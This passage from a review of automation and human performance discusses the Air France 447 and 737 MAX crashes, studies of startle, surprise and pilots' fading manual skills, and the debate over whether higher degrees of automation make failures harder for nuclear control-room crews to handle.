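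The disagreement immediately caused the autopilot to disconnect and the flight computers to change the control law, the rules by which they turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. Under the new law, the computers no longer prevented the pilot from stalling the aircraft, as they do in normal law. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep for the wings to hold it up. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

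| Time since autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The aircraft rolls to the right. The flying pilot takes over and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 11 s | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds". The nose rises to 11 degrees. |
| From about 20 s | The monitoring pilot notices the climb and asks several times for a descent. The flying pilot lowers the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. |
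| 31 s | The left-hand display shows a correct speed again. |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet and begins to fall. |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. Seconds later the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 2 min 10 s | The flying pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
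| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends at the sea surface, with the nose still 16 degrees up. |

The original fault was manageable. The procedure for unreliable airspeed calls for setting a suitable nose angle and thrust, and even in the new control law the aircraft would have stayed nearly level if the pilot had not tried to change the nose angle. But the crew did not know what the fault was. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no message on the central display identified this. The display listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast.

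Both pilots quickly became overloaded. The flying pilot struggled to level the wings because the aircraft now responded to the stick in an unfamiliar way. The monitoring pilot read out messages in no clear order. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and neither pilot mentioned the stall warning. The BEA inferred the overload from the pilots' words and actions, since the crew had died and could not report their workload.

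One feature of the automation that made the stall harder to recognise was the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show where to point the nose. The bars disappeared and came back several times. When they returned just before the continuous stall warning, they were in a new mode, set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot mentioned the change. All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise were present, and the bars may have led the flying pilot to believe that raising the nose was correct.

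The other was the stall warning. When the measured speed falls below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops. The A330 was falling so steeply that its measured speed dropped below this limit. Lowering the nose, which was the right action, made the readings valid again and set off the warning. At least twice, the flying pilot then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that raising the nose was right and lowering it was wrong.

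Both copilots had practised losing reliable airspeed in a simulator some months earlier, but without the messages they saw on the flight. They had last practised stalls when qualifying on the Airbus A320, one in 1998 and the other in 2004. Those stalls were at low altitude, and the pilots knew they were coming.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. So Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail (pilots call this adjustment trim). MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. A pilot could stop it with a thumb switch, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS lowered the nose again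 five seconds later.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, compares three flights on which the left-hand sensor read too high:

| Flight | Difference between sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered the trim several times, then switched off the electric trim | Landed safely |
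| Lion Air 610, the next day, same aircraft | About 20° | Countered the trim more than 20 times but left it switched on | Crashed; 189 dead |
| Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Switched off the trim with the nose still too low, and later apparently switched it on again | Crashed; 157 dead |

On Lion Air 610, the pilots were already dealing with several warnings before MCAS activated. The captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft left the runway, warning of an imminent stall, and kept shaking for most of the flight. Alerts then showed that the left and right instruments were giving different speeds and altitudes. The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, which the first officer had trouble finding. The pilots then retracted the flaps, a normal step after take-off, without knowing that this would allow MCAS to act.

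Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, explain why the system would have seemed unpredictable. If the autopilot wrongly trims the nose down, pulling back on the control column stops the movement. Boeing disabled that cut-off whenever MCAS was active, so pulling back did not stop MCAS. A pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabiliser could not know whether pulling would work, and the Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS.

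The captain nevertheless kept the aircraft flying by trimming the nose back up after each activation. He never mentioned it, and his steady flying hid how much work he was doing. The first officer, busy with the checklist, may not have known how much correction the aircraft needed. After 21 activations the captain handed over control. The first officer trimmed too little each time, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

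Ethiopian 302 crashed even though US regulators had told pilots after the Lion Air crash to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew did switch it off, but MCAS had already pushed the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* adds that the engines stayed at take-off thrust and that opposing the nose-down trim became increasingly difficult and finally impossible. Recorder data suggest that the crew turned the electric trim back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

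### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, trim away the extra force at once and follow a procedure they knew by heart, so it rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had wrongly expected crews to deal with such malfunctions within three seconds.

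Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement. The pilots in the test therefore did not have to identify the problem while the control column shook and their instruments disagreed, as crews in service did.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely, which suggests that the assumption was wrong for ordinary crews. The board worked from preliminary accident reports, and its chairman stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. But the Indonesian final report, as summarised by the Aviation Safety Network, reached the same conclusion about the assumptions and noted that they were consistent with industry guidelines. Other manufacturers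 could have made the same mistake. The NTSB therefore asked US regulators to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, on all airliners and not only the MAX.

The board also noted a similarity to Air France 447, where the crew received a stream of messages but did not identify the cause from them. It recommended systems that show pilots which action is most urgent when many alerts occur at once.

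### Faulty design or dependence on automation?

Some people read these crashes as evidence that pilots have come to depend too much on automation. Others blame failed sensors and poor design choices, which left the crews with problems that many competent pilots would have struggled to solve.

The design of MCAS explains the 737 MAX crashes better than pilots' dependence on automation does. The Lion Air pilots could not have grown dependent on MCAS because they did not know it existed, and it acted only when they were flying by hand. Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can overcome with the control column. None of these changes requires pilots to be more skilled, and Boeing said they would prevent the same conditions from recurring.

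The crew's actions and the aircraft's maintenance still mattered. Another crew had landed the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) describes an undetected error in a sensor's calibration and poor records of the trouble on earlier flights. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, and that Boeing's part started the chain of events but would not have caused the crash without the others.

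Air France 447 is harder to judge. Airbus and Air France knew that the probes could ice up and had begun to replace them; the airline's first modified aircraft was ready on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The missing failure message and the misleading stall warning also came from the aircraft's design. But an internal Air France safety review had found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly, and neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies.

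The BEA examined earlier flights that had also lost their speed readings in cruise and found that crews never applied the emergency manoeuvre for this failure. Most of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Yet those flights did not stray far from their paths, so blocked probes and a missed procedure were not enough to cause a crash. Air France 447 differed because the flying pilot kept pulling the nose up. The BEA could not establish why. He may have been following the flight director, carrying out an earlier wish to climb above the cloud, or concentrating on the roll. Faded flying skill is another possible cause, but it cannot be tested from one flight, and experiments on manual flying are better suited to that.

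Accident reports can show how a sequence of events led to a crash and where someone might have interrupted it, but not how often automation prevents such a sequence from starting. Nobody writes a report when an autopilot keeps an aircraft out of trouble. Thousands of flights a year safely cross the storm belt where Air France 447 crashed, nearly all of them on autopilot, and a few crashes cannot show whether pilots flying by hand would do better or worse. Investigators also have to guess at what pilots saw and thought. For example, the A330's recorder did not store the speed on the flying pilot's display or the position of his flight director bars.

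### Startle and surprise

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes "startle" from "surprise", which accounts of these crashes often use interchangeably. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang, whereas surprise is a mismatch with expectation. A pilot who sees a fuel reading drift slowly away from the planned figure may be surprised without being startled, and a thunderclap can startle someone who was expecting it.

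Startle and surprise also do different kinds of harm. Startle causes a rush of stress that can disrupt thinking and movement. Surprise forces the person to search for a new frame, as in the sensemaking model, and stress makes that search harder. The BEA attributes the force of the Air France 447 pilot's first pull on the stick partly to startle, but thinks the initial shock less easily explains why the pilot kept pulling. Surprise better fits the crew's failure to work out what was happening.

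Landman and colleagues tested the effect of surprise on 20 airline pilots, who had flown about 7,000 hours on average. In a moving simulator, the pilots learned a standard stall recovery and practised on eight upsets, four of them stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once announced in advance and once not. Half the group had the unannounced stall first. To make the unannounced stall unexpected, the experimenters said that a new part of the study, on illusions of movement, had begun. They then asked the pilot to look down and rate his motion sickness just as a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots.

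The experimenters scored four parts of the recovery: disconnecting the autothrottle early, lowering the nose before doing anything else, avoiding a second stall warning by not pulling up too hard, and using the trim. No pilot met more criteria when surprised. Six met as many as before, six met one fewer, three met two fewer and five met three fewer, an average of 1.35 fewer. All 20 still recovered without exceeding a critical safety limit.

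The experiment compares the same pilots in the same stall with and without warning, which an accident cannot do. The pilots rated the unannounced stall as more startling and surprising, but their anxiety ratings did not differ significantly and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute both times, so stress probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Distraction may explain some of it, because the pilots were looking away from their instruments only when the unannounced stall began. The effect could be larger in real flights, since these pilots had practised the recovery minutes earlier and their lives were not in danger. Landman and colleagues caution that the practice was too short to make the pilots fully proficient, and that full proficiency might protect against surprise.

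They recommend training with unexpected events, so that pilots practise changing their explanation of what is happening as well as carrying out the recovery. Their study did not test whether this training works.

### Recovering from surprise in flight

Some airlines also teach pilots a short routine for recovering from startle and surprise. Earlier studies had tested such routines only in simulators. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 239 airline pilots who use one of them, the "Reset Method", in their daily work. The pilots felt that it prepared them better mentally and reduced their stress. They used some steps more than others, and one reason they gave for not using the method was the urge to act quickly. Some found it hard to fit into urgent procedures, such as those for an aircraft upset or an emergency landing.

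These are pilots' opinions of a method they already used, so they do not show whether it improves flying. They do reveal what Vlaskamp and colleagues call the "startle paradox", that such methods are hardest to use in the situations where they would help most. On Air France 447, pausing for a few seconds would have done little harm, because the aircraft would have stayed nearly level if nobody had pulled on the stick. On Lion Air 610, the stall warning began at take-off, when the aircraft would have had almost no height to recover from a real stall. A surprised pilot may not know at first whether there is time to pause. Vlaskamp and colleagues suggest making the method shorter and simpler, and practising it in the scenarios where startle and surprise are most dangerous.

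## Airline pilots without their automation: which skills fade

Researchers test whether flying skills fade by switching off the automation in a simulator and seeing what pilots can still do well. A single crash, such as Air France 447, cannot show this. Flying without automation takes hand-eye skills, for scanning the instruments and moving the controls, and cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering what comes next and recognising that an instrument is wrong. These two kinds of skill seem to fade at different rates.

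### Four months without practice

In a classic experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught 26 university students to fly a simulated aircraft on instruments. One group flew five 50-minute practice missions and the other flew ten. Both groups then went four months without flying.

When the students came back, they had forgotten many of the procedures, the sequences of actions for normal flight and emergencies. Procedural errors, as a share of the number possible, rose by 16.5 percentage points in the group with more training and by about 20 in the other. The students' control of height, speed and bank worsened in some respects, but never by enough to matter in practice, and they regained it within four missions. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) describes a similar result from Sitterley and Berge's study of simulated spaceflight. Procedural skills faded badly after one month,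 while control skills held up fairly well until about three months.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) see this pattern reflected in the rules for pilots. A pilot who has not flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments, which demands more thought, is six months.

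The students had at most about eight hours' practice. Airline pilots have thousands and fly regularly, but they lack practice at the parts of the job that automation does for them. They can still switch the automation off now and then, and they are supposed to check its work in flight. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether that is enough to maintain their skills.

### Sixteen 747 pilots

The 16 volunteers all flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged 17,844 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each spent about five hours in a simulator at a NASA research centre. Another 747 pilot sat alongside and carried out routine requests but, on the researchers' instructions, never pointed out a problem.

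To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route with the autopilot on, by hand using the flight director's bars, and by hand with the flight director off ("raw data"). Pilots made an error if they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or drifted so far off course that the pointer reached the end of its scale. The table shows the main results as the share of assignments on which pilots made an error. A missed approach means abandoning a landing and climbing away. The researchers used the autopilot only for the arrival.

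| Assignment | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: speed | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: glideslope | – | 0% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | – | 6% | 38% |

Casner and colleagues conclude that these skills were rusty but largely intact. On the arrival and approach, the differences between conditions were not statistically significant, and pilots who drifted off the approach path quickly noticed and broke off the landing. The missed approach was an exception, with pilots on raw data getting more than a third of the speeds wrong. (The paper's text reverses this comparison, but its table and its odds ratio of 9 both show that pilots did worse on raw data.) Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised on raw data at least sometimes.

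The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the flight management computer, they had to find their way with radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do but none still practised. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked, but they had trouble keeping up with the procedure printed on the chart. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three went below the minimum altitude. Four read a lower altitude from the chart and said it aloud but did not descend. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

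Overall, pilots made errors on 17 per cent of navigation tasks, compared with 10 per cent of raw-data assignments. That gap is not huge, but the navigation errors were much larger. Pilots who missed an altitude while navigating were off by about 4,700 feet on average, compared with about 730 feet when hand-flying the arrival on raw data.

The last test examined whether the pilots could recognise failures. Without telling them, the researchers disabled the system that normally warns of faulty instruments, and then introduced three faults.

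| Fault | Pilots who checked other instruments | Consequence | Pilots who diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 69% | 75% strayed from their altitude | 81% |
| One heading indicator was skewed | 63% | 38% strayed from their heading | 56% |
| Every airspeed display was wrong | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning | 94% |

Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong. Fewer compared instruments, and all five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. With the airspeed fault, half the pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice, while the other half set it off four to 13 times. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better, perhaps because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

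### Mind-wandering, and why the result matters

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight in general or something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts took up 20.0 per cent of the time on autopilot, 11.7 per cent when pilots followed the flight director by hand and 6.9 per cent when they flew by hand using raw instrument data. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more did not fly worse by hand, but they made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings after the airspeed fault (a correlation of 0.76).

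Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills in use if they spend the time automation frees up following the flight, but let those skills fade if they think about other things.

The skills that seem to fade are the ones a pilot needs to notice that the automation is wrong. To catch a wrong entry in the flight management computer, a pilot needs an independent idea of where the aircraft should be heading, and to catch a false reading, a pilot has to compare instruments. Good manual control doesn't replace these skills, since a pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's position can still fly accurately to the wrong place. The loss is also hard to notice, because a pilot who still lands smoothly by hand has little reason to suspect that other skills have faded.

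The study does not prove that any skill faded, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers. Pilots may always have made more errors when navigating by beacon than when holding a speed, and they may always have struggled with instrument faults that came without a warning. The amount of practice could also explain part of the difference between the two kinds of skill, since 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes hand-flew with the flight director on, but none practised beacon navigation.

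The link with mind-wandering is only a correlation, and 16 pilots are too few to measure it precisely. The study found a correlation of 0.56, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Even if the link is real, it may reflect how attentive the pilots were that day more than how their skills had changed over the years. Still, the results match those of the 1971 experiment, which did have a baseline and found the same split between the two kinds of skill.

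### Pilots with more and less recent practice

Another approach is to compare pilots who differ in how much they have flown by hand recently. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline fly an approach in a simulator. They flew on one engine in a crosswind, without autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, until low cloud forced them to abandon the landing. Examiners rated 78 per cent of the pilots as flying to a desirable standard and 22 per cent to a tolerable one.

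Total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held a steadier speed on the approach (the correlation with variation in speed was −0.44, after allowing for total hours), though they did not follow the path to the runway significantly more closely. All the pilots had just completed their annual licence check, so the spread of skill was probably narrower than usual. The correlation may also arise because pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often.

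Long-haul pilots make few landings whatever their preferences, so choice matters less when they are compared with short-haul pilots. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers, nearly all picked at random by their airline. The captains had made about three landings in the past 30 days and the first officers about 17. After the autopilot failed, seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed further from the approach path than licensing standards allow. But the captains were 20 years older on average and flew the much heavier Airbus A340, while the first officers flew the A320.

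Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, accounted for age and rank by comparing 126 captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. The short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers (43 versus 36) and had left flight school longer ago, but they made about 17 landings a month, compared with two for the first officers. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance better than total hours or time since flight school.

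Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge in *Stirring the Pot* that the aircraft remain a possible confounder, although Airbus designed the two types to handle alike. In their analysis of the same flights, long-haul pilots more often flew a smooth line slightly to one side of the ideal path (47 per cent of cases, against 35 per cent for short-haul pilots), which takes less effort than constantly correcting. Part of the performance gap may therefore come from a habit of tolerating small errors, even though the researchers had asked for the greatest possible accuracy.

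The German studies found that hand-flying suffers from lack of practice, whereas Casner and colleagues found it largely intact. The results differ mostly because the studies used different standards. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, while the German studies measured every small one and used a stricter limit on the approach. A pilot can fly clearly less precisely than a colleague who lands every other day and still make few errors that would endanger the flight. None of the studies that compared pilots by recent practice tested navigation or fault-finding in the same detail, so they provide little evidence about the skills that worried Casner and colleagues most.

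### What regulators and airlines did

Regulators responded mainly by encouraging pilots to fly by hand. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) recounts the main steps. In 2013 the European regulator, EASA, recommended manual flying in every pilot's recurrent training and, where practical, on ordinary flights. The FAA made a similar point that year, and in 2017 it advised US airlines to allow and even encourage pilots to disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe. Training in preventing and recovering from upsets became mandatory in 2019. However, the rules do not require manual practice more often than the annual checks. Some airlines have added their own simulator sessions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

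The studies above cannot show whether this guidance has worked, because most of it came too late to affect their results. Haslbeck and colleagues collected their data in 2011 and 2013, and Casner and colleagues published in 2014. To measure the guidance's effect, researchers would need to test the same pilots before and after an airline changed its policy, or compare airlines with different policies.

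Accident figures are a poor guide to which skills fade. Leonidov counted 73 incidents and accidents between 2010 and 2024 in which pilots lost control of an airliner, and in 41 of them the reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. That count combines weak handling with failure to understand the situation, and the two problems may need different training.

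It is also unclear how often pilots need to practise. Leonidov estimates this by assuming that skill declines exponentially and that pilots lose 30 per cent of their cognitive skill over four months. At that rate, a pilot would fall below 80 per cent of full skill after about two and a half months. Leonidov cites Casner and colleagues for the 30 per cent figure, but they did not measure skill loss over time. In their paper, 30 per cent is the share of the variation in navigation errors associated with mind-wandering.

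Practising on passenger flights has risks too. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to hand-fly an approach to East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They left the flight director on but forgot to select its approach mode, so it gave no cue to descend. When they noticed, they switched it off and continued on raw data. The pilot flying could not stabilise the approach and let the speed fall too low, and the tail hit the runway, causing substantial damage. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and considered the pilot's manual skill inadequate. The accident is a reason for pilots to practise more, but also to do some of that practice in a simulator.

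Disconnecting the autopilot may not exercise the right skills. If the flight director and the map display stay on, the pilot moves the controls while the computer still works out where to go. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough even to maintain instrument scanning skills, and recommend some practice on raw data. For navigation and fault-finding, they suggest more frequent exercises, possibly on desktop simulators. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation more actively during normal flights, but doubt how well people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

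## Nuclear control rooms: does more automation make its failures harder to handle?

A nuclear control-room crew works largely from written procedures, for tasks such as testing safety valves or cooling the reactor after a shutdown. A computer can display the steps, check whether the plant is ready for each one, or carry them out. The studies of pilots mostly compared flying with and without automation, but control-room designers have to decide how much to automate. They need to know whether each increase in automation makes its failures harder for the crew to handle.

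Many human factors researchers think more automation makes failures harder to handle. They call this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. On this view, a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and lowers workload while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails, because operators have lost more of their awareness of the situation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a navigation aid for surgeons. A more automated aid should usually make the surgeon faster and more accurate, but do more harm when it makes an error.

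### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an influential early test in 1995. Students chose routes for car journeys with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. There were five levels of help. At the lowest, students decided alone. At the second, the program recommended a route. At the third, it acted if the student agreed, at the fourth, it acted unless the student objected, and at the highest, it decided everything. The program then broke down, and the students had to choose routes alone.

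Students who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after it broke down, and they had understood the situation less well beforehand. Both effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Skill decay cannot explain a difference that appeared within a single session. The students had also kept watching, since they knew the basic facts about as well as the others did, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people process information less deeply when they only follow someone else's decisions.

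The experiment suggested that designers could get most of the benefits of automation with few of the drawbacks by choosing a medium level. But later experiments had conflicting results, and most were too small to settle the question alone.

### What 18 experiments found

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the studies reported effect sizes, which a normal meta-analysis averages, so the team ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation and by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed.

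The measure they used, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of conditions and asks whether the one with more automation also has the higher result. If this is true of every pair, tau is +1. If the reverse is true of every pair, tau is −1, and a value near 0 means there is no consistent order. Without ties, the formula is:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The team counted two conditions as tied if the study found no statistically significant difference between them. Suppose a study compares low, medium and high automation, and performance is better in the high condition than in the other two, which are tied. In two of the three pairs, the condition with more automation has better performance, and the third pair is tied. The version of the formula that allows for ties gives 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

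The team then averaged the values across studies. In the table, *p* is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero in the predicted direction if the degree of automation made no difference. Researchers usually want *p* to be below .05.

| Result | Studies | Average tau | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | < .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
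| Self-rated workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack claim predicts, but only the benefit to routine performance is secure. The workload result just misses the usual significance threshold, and the studies conflict. With more automation, workload ratings fell in six studies, rose in two and did not change in four. Awareness fell in five studies, rose in two and did not change in four. The team used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. With the more common two-tailed test, the *p*-values for return-to-manual performance and awareness would double, and both would miss the threshold.

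Ranking also discards information. A small study that finds no statistically significant difference counts as zero, even if its results lean clearly one way, so the method may understate real effects. It also gives trivial and dangerous differences the same weight if both are statistically significant. The averages therefore give some indication of how consistently failures get harder to handle, but don't measure how much harder they get.

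Onnasch and colleagues thought the harm was greatest at the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses actions. Six of the studies compared systems on both sides of this boundary, and their average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. The researchers suggested that people remember a situation better when they have had to choose what to do about it. If so, an alarm that identifies a leaking pipe leaves the operator better prepared to take over than a program that also decides which valve to close. AI that recommends actions to plant operators would then fall on the riskier side.

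The −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six studies measured return-to-manual performance, with values of −.82 and −1, and both had Onnasch and Manzey among their authors. Two related experiments cannot show that the boundary holds for automation in general, although it makes psychological sense.

The team also rejected the rule that medium automation is best. They found that even at low levels, adding automation brought some risk along with its benefits. Where manual takeover is a serious concern, they advised designers to leave operators some role in choosing and carrying out actions.

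### A test with licensed crews

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that these results applied to real control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that 14 of the 18 experiments used students, often on tasks that people can learn in a few hours. Of the other four, one found that more automation improved routine performance, one found that more automation worsened it, and two found no significant difference. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no significant difference there either.

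*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tests the claim in a realistic setting. It analyses an experiment in which eight crews of three licensed operators used a computerised procedure system in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room and the plant's behaviour. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, from carrying out the procedure by hand to having the system do much of the work.

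Every scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system. Over about half an hour, 16 small pilot valves opened and closed in turn. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the plant was not in the state the next step required. The crew could solve the problem by closing a separate block valve. A second fault, such as a leak or a failed pump, then disturbed the plant, and finally the reactor shut down automatically. Each of these events required the relief system to operate again, so a crew that had not dealt with the stuck valve risked losing coolant. The failed valve and the second fault differed between scenarios.

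The results mostly went against the lumberjack claim. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) had presented them earlier in more detail.

| Measure | Effect of more automation | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to the failure | No significant effect | No |
| Performance of the task after the failure | No significant effect | No |
| Workload | No significant effect | No |
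| Situation awareness | Improved | No, the opposite |
| Operators' rating of cooperation with the system | Worse | Yes |
| Operators' rating of out-of-the-loop problems | Worse | Yes |

The awareness result was moderately strong. A test for any difference between the four levels only just reached statistical significance (*p* = .05), while a test for a steady rise was clearer (*p* = .01). The operators' dislike of working with the more automated versions was a stronger result, and the degree of automation accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in their cooperation ratings.

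An earlier experiment in a French simulator compared three degrees of procedure automation. More automation made routine work more efficient, as predicted, but did not change workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge the experiment's weaknesses: most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

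### What the critics say

Wickens and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack claim. Their main objection was that the claim concerns what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice, whereas in the experiment a valve in the plant broke while the procedure system worked as designed. A system that helps crews manage faults, and keeps working, might well help them more at a higher degree of automation.

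Skraaning and Jamieson think this definition of failure is too narrow. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the software worked as designed but received false input from a sensor. From the operator's point of view, automation that stops because the plant is in an unexpected state has also failed. Endsley joined the dispute in 2024 and sided with the critics on other points, but she agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that the stuck valve was representative of many real failures.

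That answers the charge that the scenario was irrelevant, but part of the objection stands. In the experiments behind the lumberjack claim, people typically lost the automation's help and had to do its job themselves, whereas the nuclear crews had to solve a plant problem that had stopped the procedure. These situations place different demands on operators, so a result from one may not hold in the other.

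The critics also noted that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether crews traded better routine work for worse handling of failures. Jamieson and Skraaning had said this in their paper. The French experiment measured both and found better routine performance without worse handling of failures, but it was too weak to support the argument.

#### Were there enough crews?

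The experiment had only eight crews, and Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, may have been low. Their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which by their calculation raised the power to 94 per cent. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (*p* = .78) or task performance (*p* = .70).

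This is their best answer to the critics, and Endsley did not address it in a later critique. But statistical power is calculated for an effect of an assumed size, so a smaller effect could still have gone unnoticed, and a fairly small delay might matter in a nuclear plant.

Endsley also pointed out that all four scenarios included a stuck relief valve, so after the first one the crews could expect another. More data of the same kind would not fix this. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the solution was far from obvious even then, since some crews found it, some tried less productive approaches and some never solved the problem. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but a task can be difficult without being surprising. Airline pilots handled the same stall less well when it came without warning, and other studies have found that people detect a first automation failure poorly and later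 ones better. The fairest comparison would use only each crew's first scenario, but that would leave about two crews at each degree of automation.

#### Did the crews really know more?

The sharpest disagreement concerns situation awareness. The researchers measured it by having operators rate, after each scenario, how important eight readings, such as pressures and temperatures, had been to what happened, then scoring how often they agreed with plant experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. An operator could therefore score well from general knowledge of the plant despite having lost track of its current state. A more common method is to stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask operators for current values.

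Endsley added that the questions came too late, because by the end of a scenario operators may have worked out what they had not understood when it mattered. She was wrong, however, to doubt the result because the margins of error for the four levels overlapped. Each crew worked at all four levels, so the test compares each crew with itself, while the published margins also include the differences between crews.

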